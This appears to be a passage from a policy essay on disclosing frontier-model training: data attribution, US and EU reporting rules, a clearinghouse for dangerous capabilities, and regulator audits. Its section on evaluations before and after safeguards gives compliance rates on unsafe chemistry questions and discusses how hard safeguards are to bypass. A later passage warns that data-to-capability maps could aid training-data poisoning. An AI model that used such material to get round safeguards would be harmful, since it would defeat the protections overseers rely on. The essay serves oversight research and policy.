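Data attribution is an attempt to find the cause directly. As *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines it, it estimates how a model's output would change if the developer removed a training example or gave it a different weight. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's weights after normal training, $\theta_{-z}$ for the weights after training without example $z$, and $f$ for a test score. The effect of removing the example is

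$$f(\theta_{-z}) - f(\theta)$$

To measure this exactly, the developer would have to train the model again for each example. With 50 billion documents, that is out of the question. A common shortcut, called an influence function, estimates how quickly the score would change if the example counted slightly more:

$$\left.\frac{\partial f(\theta_\varepsilon)}{\partial \varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0}$$

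Here the example has weight $1+\varepsilon$ in training. Removing it means setting $\varepsilon = -1$, so the method predicts the effect of a large change from that of a tiny one.

Even the shortcut takes about as much computing as a full pass through the training data if the developer scores every training example, because it has to work out how the weights would respond to each one. After a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, that would roughly double the total computing used. A developer can save compressed results and reuse them, or examine only the 1% of documents picked out by a search that needs less computing. But that search may miss documents that nobody suspected, which are the ones where attribution would be most useful.

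Each new question about the model's behaviour requires more computation. According to *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025), most methods need either an extra backward calculation through the model for every question or the solution of a very large system of equations. The paper proposes a method that only runs the model forwards when a question is asked.

A more basic problem is that many documents may contain the same fact. If a thousand papers describe a laboratory method, removing any one of them makes almost no difference, so each may get a score near zero even though the model learned the method from them. Adding up the scores doesn't solve this. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models only weakly matched what happened when researchers changed the data.

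*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Coalson and colleagues that shows both the weakness and the promise of attribution. Coalson's team looked for the documents that made a small language model toxic. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest attribution scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of all documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model considerably worse at language in general. The scores had failed to separate toxic passages from common words and unusual tokens in harmless text. When the researchers corrected for this and suppressed only the relevant tokens during training, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10.

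That experiment used models with up to 1 billion weights. Matlin and colleagues warn against conflating different claims about data. An estimate that some documents contributed to a capability doesn't establish why they did, and a plausible reason doesn't establish that removing similar documents from the next model will help. To establish that, the developer has to change the data and measure the result. A report should state whether the developer has estimated which documents contributed, proposed a reason, or run such an experiment. Without the experiment, an attribution score is only a lead for investigators, and a regulator should not require a developer to name the responsible documents, because the method can't reliably find them.

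### What the law has required

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, created the first US federal duty to report on the training of frontier models. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers had to tell the government about current and planned training, how they protected the training process and the weights, and the results of tests in which experts tried to draw out dangerous behaviour. The order did not require developers to list their training data.

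In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make this routine. A company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or planning to within six months, would have had to notify the department every quarter and then answer its questions. The rule was still a draft when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and it never took effect.

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, which is in force, requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. The documentation covers the training methods and main design choices, the computing power, the type and origin of the data, and how the developer selected and filtered it. The developer must also publish a summary of the training content on a template from the European Commission. The summary names large public datasets and, for data collected from the web,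 lists the top 10% of domains by amount of content. It mainly exists to help copyright holders and others protect their rights, so it doesn't have to connect any data with a capability.

| Duty | Who receives the information | Does a dangerous finding trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| US order, 2023 to January 2025 | Federal government | No, but developers had to include test results |
| US draft rule, 2024 | Commerce Department | No, the reports would have been quarterly |
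| EU technical documentation | AI Office, on request | No, but the office can ask for it after a finding |
| EU public summary | Everyone | No |
| Model Report under the EU Code of Practice | AI Office | No, it is due around the time of release |

The Model Report comes closest to this kind of reporting, because it includes both an outline of the training method and data and the evaluation results. The simplest improvement would be to require a short training report soon after a model crosses a threshold, without waiting for release. European developers already have to collect most of the information, so this would add little work.

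### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a US clearinghouse for findings of this kind. "Dual-use" means a capability can serve both attack and defence. The scheme borrows from cybersecurity, where researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker privately before they publish it.

Under the proposal, a developer or outside researcher who finds a dangerous capability reports it to a coordinator in the US government. Before the public learns about the danger, the coordinator passes noteworthy reports to "defenders", meaning agencies and companies that can do something about it. For instance, if a developer found that an unreleased model was good at breaking into industrial control systems, the government and the developer could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in power and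 water networks first.

Many of the experts interviewed for the proposal said existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Companies that fear penalties may then report everything and flood the coordinator, while companies unsure of their legal protection may report too little. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues therefore want developers and agencies to agree on a common way to describe and rank capabilities. They also want Congress to create the coordinator and strengthen the duty to report.

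The proposal built on the reporting duty in the 2023 order, so a mandatory version would now need a new legal basis. A voluntary version could start sooner, but it would leave out the companies least willing to share bad news.

The defenders would rarely need to know much about training. A water company needs to know which kinds of attack to expect, whatever data the model learned from. The training setup is more useful to the coordinator, which can compare reports from different developers. If three developers each report a jump in cyber capability after the same kind of reinforcement learning, the coordinator can see a pattern that none of them could see from its own results, and warn a fourth that is about to start similar training.

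### Results from before and after safeguards

A report on training should also state which version of the model the developer tested. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should report results with and without safeguards, along with evidence of how hard the safeguards are to bypass.

They illustrated this with four models from 2024. They measured how many chemistry questions each model answered correctly, as a proxy for its ability without safeguards, and how often it complied with 39 questions that a filter had classed as unsafe.

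| Model | Correct answers | Complied with unsafe questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 45% | 10–15% |

Judged by compliance alone, o1 looked as safe as the models from Anthropic and Google. But it knew as much chemistry as GPT-4o, so OpenAI had more reason to protect its weights. These figures are only illustrative because the set of unsafe questions was small and Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions of the models without safeguards.

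A developer could object that one good argument for safety is enough, so if a model lacks the dangerous capability, it may not matter whether it would refuse. Bowen and colleagues reply that its refusals still show whether the company's safeguards are likely to work on the next, more capable model. A developer could also object that it may have to create a version that never refuses just for the test, and that this version would be more valuable to thieves. Strict access controls reduce that risk, and a developer needs such a version anyway to find out what its model can do.

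Data filtering makes it harder to compare a model with and without its safeguards. Testers can switch off refusals and output filters, but they have no version of the model trained on unfiltered data. The model would score low with or without the later safeguards, and nobody could tell how much the data filtering had contributed. The developer could estimate this by training two small models, one on the full data and one on the filtered data, and report the difference in their scores.

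### Trade secrets and recipes

Companies compete partly through their choice of data and reinforcement-learning tasks, so they have a legitimate reason to keep both confidential. The total computing power and the order of the training stages are less sensitive. A regulator can inspect the most valuable material on the company's premises without taking a copy, which lowers the risk of a leak. The AI Act already requires officials to protect trade secrets in the technical documentation.

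Confidentiality is a weaker reason to withhold information that goes only to a regulator and concerns a capability that could cause mass harm, but it is still a strong reason not to give competitors the training tasks themselves. A competitor may well use tasks known to produce excellent cyber skills, because the same tasks probably make a model better at ordinary programming.

Publishing the documents a filter removed, attribution results or the prompts that brought out the capability carries the greatest risk of giving others a recipe for it. Matlin and colleagues warn that a map from data to capabilities could help someone poison a model's training data or concentrate harmful skills in a new model. If the capability came from general skill, there may be no short recipe to copy, and keeping the data secret protects less.

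The public still has a good reason to know roughly what developers filter out. *Position* (2026), a paper on alignment methods as tools for censorship, points out that the techniques that remove dangerous content can also suppress information about historical events or political views. If a company publishes the topics it filters and the share of documents it removes, outsiders can at least question a biological weapons filter that removes a fifth of all medical articles, even without seeing the blocklist.

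The high-level description of training that Shevlane and colleagues suggested still seems about right for other developers. It should be enough for them to recognise that they are training a model the same way, and an intermediary such as the clearinghouse could pass it on without revealing which company it came from.

### How a regulator could check a report

A regulator can check the computing power in two ways that should agree. Suppose a developer reports a model with 500 billion weights and 100 trillion tokens of pretraining data. By the formula from the start, the run took

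$$6 \times (5 \times 10^{11}) \times 10^{14} = 3 \times 10^{26} \text{ FLOP}$$

The company's records show 100,000 accelerators running for 87 days. If each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the total was

$$10^5 \times (4 \times 10^{14}) \times 87 \times 86{,}400 \approx 3 \times 10^{26} \text{ FLOP}$$

If the accelerators had run for 110 days instead, about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be unexplained, enough to train the 200-billion-weight model from the first example four times. There could be an innocent reason, such as failed runs or slower chips, but the regulator would know to ask about the gap. Bills from a cloud provider are harder to falsify than the developer's own records, and O'Brien, Ee and colleagues suggest that companies that supply computing power could keep records and help verify compliance.

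Training data is harder to check. If a regulator reads a random sample of 30,000 training documents and finds nothing dangerous, it can be 95% confident that the share of dangerous documents is below about 0.01%. In a collection of 50 billion documents, that could still be 5 million. Searching for particular terms and sources would find more than random sampling. The regulator could also ask the model to complete passages from texts the company says it removed. If the model can recite them, the filter failed or the report is wrong, though a failure to recite them proves little.

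To make sure that the company shows the data it actually used, the regulator could require it to record digital fingerprints of its datasets and checkpoints during training. Any later change to a file would alter its fingerprint. The regulator could then pick two neighbouring checkpoints and supervise the company as it repeats the training between them. If the result differs much from the later checkpoint, something is missing from the report. Repeating one day of the 87-day run would add about 1% to the computation it required.

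Testing the explanation requires an experiment. The regulator, or a contractor with the right expertise, could train two small models, one with the suspected data and one without. It could also test the full model. Bowen and colleagues want safety agencies to have access to versions without safeguards, under strict security. These checks would need technical staff and secure computers, so it makes sense to reserve the expensive ones for models that have crossed a threshold.

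### A sample report

In this example, a model called Alder-3 has crossed its developer's threshold for helping with known biological weapons. The regulator and other developers receive their parts of the report within days, and the public part appears when the developer releases the model or after 90 days, whichever comes first. The model and all the figures are made up.

| Part of the report | Content | Public | Other developers | Regulator |
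|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Alder-3 can significantly help people with basic training make a known biological weapon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Size | 500 billion weights. Pretraining: 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Reinforcement learning: 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data | 70% web pages, 18% code, 8% books and papers, 4% text written by other models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Filter | Removed 0.9% of documents, on 12 topics related to biological weapons. Missed about 6% of such documents in a test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
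| Filter details | Blocklist, classifier and removed documents | No | No | Inspection on site |
| When the capability appeared | Virology test: 31% after pretraining on general data, 52% after a further stage on scientific papers, 55% after reinforcement learning. Warning level: 45% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Likely cause | The stage on scientific papers. Two small models scored 27% with the laboratory papers and 19% without them | In outline | Yes | Yes |
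| Attribution | The 500 papers with the highest influence scores. Not yet confirmed by retraining | No | No | Inspection on site |
| Reinforcement-learning tasks | 40,000 tasks: 60% coding, 30% maths, 10% general science. None on virology | In outline | Yes | Yes |
| Full tasks and grading programs | All 40,000 | No | No | Inspection on site |
| Safeguards | Useful answers to dangerous questions: 61% without safeguards, 2% with them | Only whether each result is above the limit | Yes | Yes |
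| Test methods | Prompts and tools that brought out the capability | No | No | Yes |
| Doubts | The small models may not behave like the large one. Nobody has tested the model with a laboratory database attached | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Records for checking | Accelerator logs, cloud bills, fingerprints of datasets and checkpoints | No | No | Yes |
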